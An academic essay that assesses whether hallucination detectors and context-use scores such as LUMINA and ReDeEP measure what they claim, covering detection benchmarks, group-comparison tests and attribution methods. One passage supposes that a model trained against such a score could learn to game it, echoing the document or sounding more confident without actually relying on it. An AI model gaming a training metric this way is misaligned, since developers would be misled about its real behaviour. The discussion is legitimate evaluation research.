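The best evidence against the sceptical view comes from tests on long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write detailed responses, used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to check the names, dates and citations, and trained probes to flag the unsupported ones. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. It also scored 0.87 on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts it had not been trained on, where none of the uncertainty measures exceeded 0.65.

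The model wrote these answers itself, which avoids the problem of prepared answers. A shortcut based on the question is also less useful, because one response can contain both real and invented names, which the probe has to tell apart. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short trivia answers. Probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, which suggests that some of the poor transfer in earlier work came from narrow training data.

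The labels aren't perfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels, and Claude found 81% of planted errors in a test but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The probes' advantage also varied. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary entropy scored higher than the linear probe on trivia questions, 0.94 to 0.92.

Obeso and colleagues also tested the 70B model's linear probe on mathematics problems. It reached 0.86, although it had been trained to detect invented names and similar details. They suggest the probe may have learned a broader sign of correctness. But they scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, and a long solution has more chances to contain a high score. If the model makes more mistakes on problems that need long solutions, length could explain part of the result.

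These findings are compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suited to false relationships between real things, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. An invented name or citation is more likely to be an unassociated error, the kind that Cheang and colleagues found easy to detect. A probe could therefore do well on long answers but still miss many errors about famous people.

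The versions of Obeso and colleagues' probes that also fine-tune part of the model worked almost as well on other models' answers as on their own model's, usually within 0.02 to 0.04. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a detector designed for this, which reads the hidden states of a separate observer model as it processes the answer. Such detectors are useful for monitoring, but as with LUMINA's cross-model test, they can succeed without showing whether the model that wrote the answer was recalling a fact.

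A signal of recall would still be useful if researchers labelled it as one. When the model seems to recall little about a subject, a system could search for documents or warn users that the model is guessing. Cheang and colleagues' classes are a reasonable starting point, because they come from an intervention that measures how much an answer depends on the subject's name, whether or not the answer is true. Researchers developing such a score would need to compare subjects of similar fame, since page views alone did so well.

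The relationship between recall and hallucination also depends on the task. Cheang and colleagues asked questions without providing documents, and weak recall was often associated with errors. Sun and colleagues, like Yeh and colleagues, studied prompts with documents and treated heavy reliance on the model's weights as a warning sign. A high score on a valid measure of recall could therefore predict fewer errors when there are no documents and more errors when there are.

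## Does detecting hallucination show that a score measures context use?

Most of the evidence for context-use and knowledge-use scores is that they detect faithfulness errors. This doesn't show what the scores measure, because the document may not support an answer that came from it, and may support one that came from memory. Source and outcome can therefore combine in four ways.

### Source and outcome

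In the "Paris" example, the model can give a supported answer either by copying the word from the encyclopedia entry or by recalling it from memory.

Chen and colleagues give examples of unsupported answers in their material on TRIVIA+, a benchmark of natural errors in answers based on documents. One answer gives Bank of America's stock price on August 8, 2024 as 39.53. The document contains that figure but is dated August 1, so the answer contradicts the document, even though the model most likely took the number from it. In another example, a passage about the Battle of Gettysburg mentions heavy casualties without giving a number, and the answer adds that there were over 50,000. That figure probably came from memory. It is close to historians' usual estimate, but the annotation rules count the whole answer as unfaithful because of it.

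In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 70 come from the document, of which 10 are unsupported, and 30 come from memory, of which 15 are unsupported. If an instrument that always identified the source correctly were used to detect hallucination by flagging every answer from memory, it would catch 15 of the 25 unsupported answers and wrongly flag 15 of the 75 supported ones, for an AUROC of 0.70. A perfect hallucination detector would do no better if it were used to identify answers from memory. It would miss 15 of those 30 answers and wrongly attribute 10 of the 70 answers from the document to memory, for an AUROC of 0.68.

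These proportions are invented, and RAGTruth and HalluRAG don't record the real ones. But in this example, a score with an AUROC of 0.85 for hallucination would have to respond to something other than the source. Detecting hallucination is still some evidence that a score measures the source. Half of the answers from memory are unsupported, compared with one in seven from the document, so a valid measure of source should detect hallucination better than chance. Brink and colleagues found a link of this kind, with higher error rates when their probe indicated the wrong source.

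### The detection record

Yeh and colleagues ran LUMINA, ReDeEP and several simpler detectors on the same answers, using each model to score its own output. The table shows the AUROC for LUMINA, ReDeEP and a baseline that averages the model's entropy over the answer.

| Dataset and model | ReDeEP | LUMINA | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.727 | 0.765 | 0.696 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.806 | 0.857 | 0.768 |
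| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.750 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.762 | 0.769 | 0.761 |
| HalluRAG, Llama-2-7B | 0.677 | 0.915 | 0.910 |
| HalluRAG, Llama-2-13B | 0.765 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral-7B | 0.787 | 0.990 | 0.919 |

LUMINA did best in every row except Llama-3-8B, where ReDeEP was slightly ahead. But on HalluRAG, entropy beat ReDeEP for all three models, nearly matched LUMINA for Llama-2-7B, and also did well for Mistral-7B. Entropy measures general uncertainty, so a score can get a high AUROC on this dataset without isolating the model's use of a document.

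The HalluRAG results also come from very few answers. Yeh and colleagues used only the questions that the passage could answer, and their precision and recall figures imply about 79 answers for each of the three models, with 20, 12 and 10 hallucinated. Mistral-7B had the ten, so a single hallucinated answer could change its AUROC by up to 0.1, more than LUMINA's lead over entropy.

ReDeEP's advantage over entropy on RAGTruth depends on who ran the baseline. Sun and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.591 for entropy with both sizes of Llama 2, which put token-level ReDeEP ahead by 0.14 and 0.23. In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, it led by only 0.03 and 0.04. Sun and colleagues also reported identical figures for the two models, to four decimal places, on several baselines, which suggests a copying error. The smaller lead is probably more accurate, and it makes it more plausible that ReDeEP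 mostly detects uncertainty.

A supervised probe can also match the context and knowledge scores at detecting hallucination without separating context from knowledge. Yeh and colleagues trained SAPLMA, a probe that learns only to predict the hallucination label. It scored 0.807 on RAGTruth for Mistral-7B, above both ReDeEP and LUMINA, but it scored lower than LUMINA for the two Llama 2 models.

LUMINA's context and knowledge scores detect hallucinations better together than either does alone. This is expected if the scores measure different things, but it doesn't show that they do, because any two detectors that make partly different mistakes can improve each other. *Grounding Probes* describes averaging the score of a probe, which had an AUROC of 0.894, with that of a text classifier that marks unsupported passages, which had an AUROC of 0.864. The average reached 0.924, though neither detector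 is presented as measuring a source.

The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, but *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) also tested newer ones, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Its context-use score, the Dark Matter Ratio, divides the length of the part of a hidden state that has almost no effect on the output vocabulary by the length of the whole state. Combined with Sun and colleagues' knowledge score, the ratio detected unfaithful summaries of news articles better than ReDeEP and LUMINA in all six models tested.

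This score and those of Sun and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues are three very different context-use scores that help detect hallucinations. If all three measure context use, they should tend to be high for the same answers. AUROC can't show whether they are, since two detectors can have the same AUROC and disagree about most individual answers. Correlating the scores with one another would be an easy test, though they might also agree because all three track uncertainty.

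### Scoring one model's answers with another

When a model processes its own answer again after the original prompt, its hidden states are essentially the same as when it generated the answer. A score computed from those states could therefore show what the model relied on, but a score from a different model's states can't, because that model didn't generate the answer.

Yet a model can often score another model's answers successfully. Yeh and colleagues used six models, including Qwen3-4B and Llama 4, to compute LUMINA scores for answers written by seven models, including GPT-4. When Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B computed the scores, they report stable results across the models that wrote the answers. Tan and colleagues report an F1 of 75.4% for their Qwen3-0.6b classifier on GPT-4.1 mini's answers, against 74.7% on Qwen's own. GPT-5 reached 76.9% on the GPT-4.1 mini answers when asked directly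 whether each was faithful.

Tan and colleagues justify the method by arguing that an answer based on a document should rely more on context than on memory, whichever model wrote it. They conclude that any model's internal signals can show how much the answer relied on each. But the signals come from the model that reads the answer, and Tan and colleagues give no reason to think they show what the model that wrote it relied on.

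For example, suppose GPT-4 writes from memory that a small town's museum opened in 1953, and the document gives the same year. Llama-2-7B, which hasn't memorized the year, will predict "1953" when given the document and something else when given an unrelated one, so LUMINA's context score will be high. That score correctly describes Llama-2-7B, which needs the document to predict the year, but not GPT-4, which didn't use it.

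In this setting, LUMINA's context score measures how much the document changes the reader's next-word predictions over the course of the text. It only roughly measures how well the reader can predict the text from the document, because it compares two predictions for the next word and ignores the word that actually follows. If GPT-4 had written "1963", the score at that position would have been the same. How much the predictions change often depends on how closely the text follows the document, so the score can help find unsupported answers without revealing anything about how GPT-4 produced them.

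For two models of similar size and age, the reader's dependence on the document is a plausible estimate of the author's. Language models learn from similar text, so a fact that one has to look up is probably one that the other has to look up too. With a small reader and a much more knowledgeable author, the estimate should tend to overstate the author's use of the document. Before relying on the estimate, researchers would need to compare the two models' scores on the same answers and check them against evidence of where the author actually got its answers.

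A formula that detects hallucinations in another model's answers might still measure reliance on context when a model scores its own. But its accuracy on another model's answers shows how well it can detect hallucinations without measuring that reliance. Chen and colleagues ran ReDeEP on Llama-2-7B and found an AUROC of 0.747 on that model's own RAGTruth answers and 0.737 on answers from all six models. On Llama-2-13B, the figure fell from 0.798 to 0.727. The larger drop might mean that the 13B model's scores contain information about its own processing, or that its own answers were easier to judge, since the two sets of answers weren't the same. When Yeh and colleagues compared two scoring models on the same Llama-3-8B answers, Llama-3-8B had no advantage from having written them.

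Detectors trained to read other models' answers do even better. With a 14-billion-parameter observer model, the probe in *Grounding Probes* had an AUROC of 0.811 on GPT-4's answers and 0.916 on Llama-2-13B's. LUMINA's was 0.857 when Llama-2-13B scored its own answers. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on 15,090 labelled answers. The probe also needed to read the answer, since probes on the token just before the answer scored only about 0.52. The question and document alone were therefore almost no help in predicting hallucination.

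*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) compared seven reader models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. Each reader's best AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.814 and 0.837. The smallest model must have stored far fewer facts than the largest, so this kind of detection seems to depend little on the reader's own knowledge. Singh and colleagues describe hallucination as "a property of how well the answer matches the source". However, their classifiers also received another detector's verdict and the word overlap between answer and document, which would reduce the differences between readers.

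A detector may not need the document to detect hallucinations. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a text classifier trained on HaluEval had an overall F1 of 0.91, which fell to 0.82 without the document in its input. The loss was only about 1% on question answering but 24% on summaries. HaluEval's errors are artificial and easier to spot than natural ones, but the result shows that a detector can be accurate on a benchmark without measuring the use of a document at all.

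### What LUMINA gets wrong

Errors can also help distinguish a measure from a detector, since a valid measure of source should make particular mistakes when used to detect hallucinations. Yeh and colleagues examined 40 of LUMINA's errors on RAGTruth themselves, then had GPT-5 classify the causes of 50 missed hallucinations and 50 false alarms.

GPT-5 attributed 64% of the misses to low hallucination scores on summaries. Most of each summary followed the article, but some of it contradicted it. LUMINA averages scores over all the tokens, so a few wrong ones have little effect. If 95 tokens score 0.1 and five wrong ones score 0.8, the average is 0.135. A faithful answer to a different kind of task, where tokens typically score 0.2, would get a higher hallucination score.

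This is a serious fault in a detector, since a reader of the summary needs to know about the wrong detail. It is much weaker evidence against LUMINA as a measure of context use, because the model did take most of the summary from the article, so a valid measure averaged over the whole text should be high.

GPT-5 attributed 24% of the false alarms to poor documents. The passages were vague or irrelevant, and the answering model either responded that it couldn't answer or filled the gap from its own knowledge. When it filled the gap, a high knowledge score may be correct even though the annotators found no hallucination.

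GPT-5 attributed another 32% of the false alarms to wrong labels. Yeh and colleagues mention fabricated restaurant menus that annotators had overlooked, and the many extra errors found in RAGTruth++ make this explanation plausible. But GPT-5 reviewed only cases where LUMINA disagreed with the label. To show that LUMINA had detected the annotators' mistakes, Yeh and colleagues would also need to have GPT-5 review answers where LUMINA agreed with the label. If GPT-5 judged 32% of those labels wrong too, the figure for false alarms would not be evidence that LUMINA detects labeling errors.

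The remaining 44% of false alarms fitted neither category. Yeh and colleagues observe that the unexplained errors often had nearly equal context and knowledge scores, and they suggest adjusting the balance between the two scores for each task. That might well improve detection, but it wouldn't help establish what either score measures, because the balance would be tuned to predict the hallucination labels.

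### When accuracy is enough

Someone who runs a RAG system may not care whether a score measures context use. If the score accurately detects unsupported answers, it works as a detector even if it lacks construct validity.

Detection accuracy is enough when the detector is used on the kind of task it was tested on and every warning leads to the same action. A help desk that passes all flagged answers to a member of staff needs to know how many errors the flags catch and how many flags are false. *Grounding Probes* offers a detector whose output estimates only the probability that an answer is unsupported. The help desk should still test it on its own answers, because at the default threshold the probe's F1 was 0.76 across all six models in RAGTruth but only about 0.40 for the two that hallucinated in roughly 10% of their answers.

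Detecting hallucinations accurately is not enough for choosing a remedy, because errors with different causes can get the same score. If the model neglected the document, strengthening the document's influence may help. If it found the right passage and then garbled it, a clearer passage or a separate check of names and numbers might work better. Attention patterns suggest that about three-quarters of the errors Sun and colleagues examined were of this second kind, but their own remedy, AARF, treats both kinds the same way. Scores from another model are even less suitable for choosing a remedy, and Tan and colleagues accept that steering a model's output would require access to that model's own layers.

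Whether an answer came from context or memory matters even when the answer is correct. In the subscription-plan example, a perfect hallucination detector would flag nothing until the terms changed, but the company could have used a valid measure of source to detect the problem earlier.

A score can also become worse at detecting hallucination on a new task. On TRIVIA+, whose documents run to 94,000 characters, Chen and colleagues found that ReDeEP's AUROC fell to 0.593 with Llama-2-7B and 0.600 with Llama-2-13B. Part of the drop came from giving the same default score to every answer that needed too much memory to process, which was 14% of answers for the smaller model and 22% for the larger. A language model asked to judge the answers directly reached 0.766.

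Singh and colleagues measured the size of the feed-forward layers' output, which they compare to Sun and colleagues' knowledge score. Its relationship with hallucination reversed when they moved from training documents of at most 1,200 characters to a collection whose documents averaged about 3,000. They believe the longer documents made the models rely more on context and less on memory.

If they are right, the signal might still measure the use of memory, with only its connection to hallucination changed. The detector would still have failed, but a user with evidence of construct validity would have known that the measure still worked and that only the rule for interpreting it needed to change. A user with only a record of past accuracy can't distinguish this case from one in which the signal has stopped measuring anything useful.

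The practical argument is weakest when developers train a model against the score. Yeh and colleagues suggest that LUMINA could inform new training objectives. A model rewarded for a high context score under Sun and colleagues' formula could learn to echo the document's wording, whether or not that wording answered the question. One rewarded for a low knowledge score under LUMINA could learn to be more confident, because that score rises with entropy. Either change could improve the score without making the model rely more on the document. Past detection accuracy gives little assurance against this, because it was measured on models that had not been trained to change their scores.

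## Do group comparisons and significance tests rule out other explanations?

Besides measuring detection accuracy, Yeh and colleagues chose four comparisons in which a valid score should differ between two groups of answers, and checked each with a t-test. A t-statistic is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, which is how much that difference would typically vary from sample to sample. In samples this large, a t-statistic above about 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test.

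| Prediction | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context score: higher with documents than without | 79.85 | 73.49 | 94.15 | 88.70 |
| Context score: higher for summaries than for question answering | 27.67 | 20.51 | 6.35 | 6.21 |
| Knowledge score: higher without documents than with | 101.20 | 91.00 | 102.44 | 109.26 |
| Knowledge score: higher for business descriptions than for summaries | 15.36 | 7.71 | 15.85 | 9.69 |

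The answers came from RAGTruth, except for some that Yeh and colleagues had the models write without documents. All sixteen results were significant at the 0.1% level, and Yeh and colleagues conclude that these results validate both scores.

Psychologists call this known-groups validation. Cronbach and Meehl's example was a questionnaire on attitudes to the church, which its designers checked by comparing church members with people who didn't attend. If the two groups had scored the same, that would have cast serious doubt on the questionnaire. A difference is weaker evidence in its favor, because churchgoers may also be older than other people, and a questionnaire that measured age would then show a difference too.

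### A score that would pass all four

The length of the prompt would pass LUMINA's tests. Take the number of words in the prompt as a context score, and the same number with a minus sign as a knowledge score. According to Niu and colleagues, the passages for question answering average 243 words and the data for business descriptions 354. The two sets of news articles for summaries average about 555 words when combined. (The instructions around them add too few words to change this order.)

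Prompt length does not depend on what the model does with the prompt, yet it passes both context tests, because prompts with documents are longer than prompts without them and prompts for summaries are longer than prompts for questions. Negative prompt length passes both knowledge tests, because it is higher without documents and higher for business descriptions than for summaries.

Because of its design, LUMINA's context score is much more likely than prompt length to measure context use, but the four tests add little evidence for this if prompt length can also pass them.

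### Answers with and without documents

LUMINA's context score normally compares the retrieved document with a random one, but Yeh and colleagues don't explain what they compared when there was no retrieved document. Their notation for the test replaces the document with an empty set, and the usage example they published with their code covers only the normal case.

If neither prompt contained a document, the two distributions would be identical and the score would be zero, so answers written with documents would have higher scores by definition. If Yeh and colleagues compared an empty context with a random document, the score would measure how much irrelevant text disturbs the model, and the test could at least fail to find a difference.

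The two groups also contain different answers, because the models wrote new ones for the no-document condition. Any difference in length or wording could therefore contribute to the result.

RAGTruth's instructions may also affect the context score. The question-answering prompt includes an instruction to reply "Unable to answer based on given passages" if the passages lack the information. Suppose the question is how long to boil an egg, and the random document is about tax law. A model that follows this instruction would start its reply with "Unable", even if it could answer the question without a document. If Yeh and colleagues kept the instruction, the first word of the original answer would therefore get a high context score whether or not the model needed the retrieved document.

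For the knowledge score, Yeh and colleagues had each model process the same answer twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without. This is a better comparison because the wording of the answer can't explain the difference in scores. But in the run without the document, the model only read an answer it had written with the document's help, rather than writing a new one.

Two-thirds of RAGTruth's items are requests for a news summary or a description of a business. Without the document, the model has nothing to summarise. Suppose a summary of a recent article names a town's new mayor. The model can predict the name easily when the article is in the prompt, but without the article it has to spread probability over many names, and none may stand out until the last layers. LUMINA's knowledge score would probably rise, even though the model has no memory of the mayor.

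A measure of general uncertainty would probably pass this test too. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) measured predictive entropy as models answered factual questions. Predictive entropy is high when a model gives its own sampled answers low probability. On PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, adding the right document lowered average entropy from 1.29 to 0.34 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.51 to 0.51 for Mistral-7B. When Llama gave the same correct answer with and without the document, average entropy still fell from 1.24 to 0.34. Six other uncertainty measures also fell on average for both models.

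Even an irrelevant document lowered the average entropy, to 1.11 for Llama and 0.94 for Mistral. For Mistral, this was more than half the drop produced by the right document. The effect didn't appear among questions whose answer stayed the same, so it may depend on the irrelevant text changing the model's answer. Still, these results make it hard to attribute a lower knowledge score to the model's use of a document. LUMINA's knowledge score is especially vulnerable because its formula makes it rise with intermediate-layer entropy.

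The test also uses a different score from the detector. Yeh and colleagues state their prediction for the information processing rate before correction, but the detector uses a corrected score that lowers the rate for unlikely words. Removing the document should make many of the answer's words less likely, so the correction would lower the score in the condition where Yeh and colleagues expect it to be higher. The corrected score might still pass, but the reported test doesn't establish that.

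Yeh and colleagues report these tests only for their own scores, but Sun and colleagues' scores would probably pass some of them too. Their context score measures resemblance to the document, and summaries tend to reuse an article's words. Their knowledge score usually rose when Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed the search results in a multi-agent experiment, which is close to the no-document test. If both pairs of scores passed, the tests would give no reason to prefer LUMINA's.

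### Summaries, questions and restaurants

Yeh and colleagues expected summaries to depend on the context more than answers to questions do. That expectation is reasonable for RAGTruth, because its questions concern everyday life and a model could answer many of them from memory.

The prompts also differ in how much information remains without the document. When Yeh and colleagues replace the passages in a question-answering prompt, the model still has the topic because the question remains. A summary prompt asks only for a summary of "the following news" within a word limit, so replacing the article removes every clue to the topic, which should change the predictions more. Part of the difference therefore comes from how RAGTruth's designers wrote the prompts, although one could fairly call this effect context use, since the topic of a summary does come from the article.

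The prompts also differ in that only the question-answering prompt tells the model to refuse when the passages don't help. This instruction should raise the context score for questions, which works against the prediction.

The result for Mistral also counts against the context score merely tracking hallucination. In the full dataset, 65% of Mistral's summaries contained unfaithful content, compared with 38% of its answers to questions. If the score only tracked hallucination, it should have been lower for the summaries, but it was higher. This is the most informative of the sixteen results, although it has the smallest t-statistic, at 6.21.

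The prediction about business descriptions is less well supported. Yeh and colleagues say that writing them requires more internal knowledge than summarising news, but they don't explain why. RAGTruth's prompt instructs the model to use only the data provided and not to make up information. The model has to turn fields such as "RestaurantsTakeOut": true into sentences like "Customers can order takeout", whereas a summary can repeat the article's own words. If predictions settle later when a model has to put data into words, the knowledge score would be higher for business descriptions even if the model recalled no extra knowledge.

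Business descriptions also contain far more hallucinations. For Llama-2-13B, 95% of descriptions had at least one, compared with 31% of summaries. Many hallucination detectors would therefore pass this test, whatever they measured. But hallucination is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because among the three models with published rates, Llama-2-13B had the widest gap in hallucination rates but the smallest t-statistic.

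### How many observations are there?

Yeh and colleagues ran their tests on more than 65,000 tokens. An ordinary t-test treats the tokens as independent, but those in the same answer share a question, a retrieved document and a random document. If the random document disturbs the model, it may raise the context score throughout the answer. At 150 tokens per answer, 65,000 tokens come from only about 430 answers, close to the 450 that each model has in RAGTruth's test set.

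Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such data. They come from the social sciences, where researchers often survey many people from the same school or village. The calculation starts with the ordinary standard error and adds a term for how similar the observations within a cluster are:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of tokens, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different tokens i and j from the same answer. If scores within an answer tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

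When all answers have m tokens and the correlation between two tokens from the same answer is ρ, the formula amounts to multiplying the squared standard error by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 150 tokens and a correlation of just 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 149 × 0.05 = 8.45. This makes the standard error √8.45 ≈ 2.9 times as large and reduces Mistral's t from 6.21 to about 2.1. At a correlation of 0.1, t falls to about 1.6, just short of significance at the 5% level.

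The table applies this correction to the lowest t-statistic from each test. A correlation of 1 means that all tokens in an answer have the same score, so each answer counts as a single observation.

| Prediction | Reported | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context score: documents above no documents | 73.49 | 25.3 | 18.4 | 6.0 |
| Context score: summaries above questions | 6.21 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
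| Knowledge score: no documents above documents | 91.00 | 31.3 | 22.8 | 7.4 |
| Knowledge score: descriptions above summaries | 7.71 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Both comparisons between documents and no documents remain significant in every model, even in the extreme case. The difference between summaries and questions is robust for the two Llama 2 models but doubtful for Llama-3-8B and Mistral. The difference between descriptions and summaries remains significant in all four models at a correlation of 0.1, but it would lose significance in Llama-2-13B at about 0.14.

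These correlations are assumptions, because Yeh and colleagues don't report the real ones. In three evaluations of Anthropic's models, Miller found clustered standard errors between 1.10 and 3.05 times the ordinary standard errors. Given the sizes of the clusters, this implies correlations of very roughly 0.1 to 0.5. But his clusters were questions about the same passage or translations of the same question. Tokens in an answer may be less alike, since a name and the comma after it can have very different scores. Anyone with the token scores could check this quickly. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language model evaluations, includes the necessary methods, which are decades old.

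A t-statistic grows with the number of observations, so its size doesn't show how easily one can distinguish the two groups, although Yeh and colleagues write that it does. If 65,000 tokens were split equally between summaries and answers to questions, a t of 6.21 would correspond to a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations. If the scores also had bell-shaped distributions, a random token from a summary would have a higher context score than a random token from an answer about 51% of the time. By the same calculation, the first test's results correspond to substantial differences of between 0.58 and 0.74 standard deviations.

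The clustered standard errors show how precisely Yeh and colleagues measured the difference, but they don't rule out other explanations. Prompt length or uncertainty could also produce a real, precisely measured difference.

### Would a wrong score have failed?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that the claim would probably have failed it if it were false. On this view, the number of tests a score passes matters less than which other explanations those tests could rule out. If LUMINA's knowledge score measured only uncertainty, it would very probably still be higher without documents, so comparing scores with and without documents is not a severe test of whether it measures anything more, even with a t-statistic of 109.

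Yeh and colleagues can fairly reply that their tests could have refuted the scores. A context score that was no higher with documents than without would have been very hard to defend, at least if the no-document score wasn't zero by definition. They also tested something that earlier researchers had neglected. Known-groups tests are a sensible first check because a score can fail them, and a failure can spare researchers a more elaborate study.

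Running the same tests on rival scores, such as entropy and prompt length, would show how well the tests rule out other explanations. If these scores also pass, researchers need a different comparison, preferably one that holds the obvious rivals fixed.

Lei and Liu controlled for prompt length. Besides the sentence deletions described earlier, they used LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens prompts by dropping words, to cut passages to half their length. They then made two versions of each shortened passage, removing words from the evidence for the answer in one and the same number of words from elsewhere in the other. They refilled both with other words from the original so that the prompts had exactly the same length. Their adaptation of LUMINA's context score was higher for the version with evidence words removed in 70.0% of cases. Prompt length alone would get exactly 50%. The Jensen-Shannon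 divergence reached 74.4%, and Lei and Liu's own measure reached 83.2%.

This is a stricter test than any of the original four, and LUMINA's context score did clearly better than chance. Lei and Liu calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, which avoids treating related observations as independent.

Their design does not rule out a change in the model's confidence as the explanation. Lei and Liu prove that, when the probabilities are made nearly even, the Jensen-Shannon divergence separates into a change in the model's overall confidence and a change in the pattern of its preferences. LUMINA's context score also responds to confidence. If "Paris" and "Lyon" are the only options and their embeddings are at right angles, the score is 0.09 when the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.9 to 0.6. "Paris" is still the first choice after that fall. Losing the evidence could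 cause it, but so could any edit that made the passage harder to read.

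## What counts as use when the document and the weights hold the same answer?

Suppose the prompt contains an encyclopedia entry with the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", and the model knows this fact well. With the entry, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1. With an unrelated document instead, it gives them 0.88 and 0.12. LUMINA's context score, which compares the two distributions, is then only 0.0004, versus 0.49 in the earlier example, where the model needed the entry.

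The low score correctly indicates that the model would have answered "Paris" anyway, but the model may still have read the answer in the entry. Similarly, if someone cuts a hospital's mains supply, its backup generator keeps the lights on, even though the mains was powering them before.

### Dependence, transmission and sufficiency

"The model used the document" can mean that the model would have answered differently without the document (dependence). It can also mean that information from the document passed through the model and helped produce the answer (transmission), or that the document would have been enough to produce the answer without memory (sufficiency).

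In the example, the answer doesn't depend on the entry. The entry is probably sufficient, since a model that had never learned the fact could answer from it. The two distributions don't show whether transmission took place. The same is true of the model's memory on all three points.

Philosophers of causation call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. If two stones hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, the window would still have broken if either one had been removed. In a related case, called preemption, one stone breaks the window and the other flies through the empty frame a moment later. Removing the first stone would still leave a broken window, even though that stone alone broke it. Similarly, if a model answers "Paris" both with and without the document, comparing the answers can't show whether the document and memory both contributed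 when the document was present, or only one of them did.

A correct answer without the document shows that the model can recall the fact, but not that it did so when the document was present. Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that documents can suppress recall.

The same difficulty arises within documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied 420 questions about long documents such as financial reports, where the text often repeats a number from a chart. They selected questions that a model answered correctly and whose key fact appeared in several places. When they masked only the place that the benchmark's annotators had marked, between 76% and 94% of the answers stayed correct across four models. When they masked every copy they had found, between 20% and 53% stayed correct. Each percentage comes from only 25 to 32 questions, but the drop is large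 for every model. Masking the marked place alone would have made the document look unnecessary for many answers that depended on it.

Yuan and colleagues point out that even masking every copy can't show which one the model read. A model's memory is in effect another copy, which editing the prompt can't mask. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest survival rate after full masking, at 53%. Some of the surviving answers may have come from memory, but missed copies and lucky guesses could also explain them.

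### Scores that work by removing text

Researchers usually measure context use by removing parts of the context. The simplest method is leave-one-out attribution, which Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define as

score(sᵢ) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

R is the model's original response, Q is the question, C is the context, and sᵢ is one source in C, such as a sentence. The entry scores 1.50 if removing it lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.2, but only 0.02 if the probability falls to 0.88.

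Scoring each source takes a separate run of the model, so Liu and colleagues developed shortcuts. One is to compute the scores with a smaller model from the same family. On HotpotQA, these correlated highly with the scores from a 70-billion-parameter model. This is riskier for obscure facts, since the small model may need a document that the large one doesn't. Another shortcut assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is about the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately. This worked well on HotpotQA, with a correlation of 0.97, but it fails when sentences repeat each other. If two sentences in a paragraph both name Paris, each may score near zero while the paragraph scores highly.

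In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) instead remove random combinations of sources, keeping each source with probability one half. They record the probability p of the original response and repeat the process, typically 32 times. They then convert each p to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sources were present. Because a statement usually depends on only a few sources, they add a penalty that pushes most of the coefficients to zero, and use the remaining coefficients as the scores.

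Suppose a model doesn't know the capital of France, and two sentences in the prompt each name it. The probability of "Paris" is 0.9 if either sentence is present and 0.1 if both are missing. Removing one sentence doesn't change the probability, so leave-one-out gives each a score of zero. Adding a sentence raises the logit by 4.4 when the other is absent and by zero when the other is present, so the linear model gives each sentence the average, a weight of 2.2 before the penalty.

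Shapley values, which come from game theory, give the same result here. They are calculated by adding the sources one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each source contributes. A sentence contributes 4.4 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies this method to whole documents and states that the exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of them. One step also assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper describes as unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

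*MaxShapley* (2025) uses a language model to split the answer into key points, then rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a group of sources depends only on its best rating for each point, so overlapping sources compete for credit. This is a reasonable way to share credit between websites, but it measures how well the sources support the answer, not whether the model that wrote it relied on them.

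None of these methods treats the weights as a source. If the model already knows the capital, the probability of "Paris" stays at 0.9 whichever sentences are present, and leave-one-out, ContextCite and Shapley values all give both sentences a score of zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a source that supports a statement can score low if the model knows the fact and doesn't rely on the context. They consider this correct because they want to find the sources that caused a statement, not all those that support it. But a source can also score low when the model did rely on the context but could have answered from memory without it.

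Researchers could include memory in a Shapley calculation if they had a version of the model that lacked the fact. With the same numbers, the document and the weights would each get 2.2. That even split follows a convention for sharing credit, and it would be the same even if the model had copied the word from the entry and recalled nothing.

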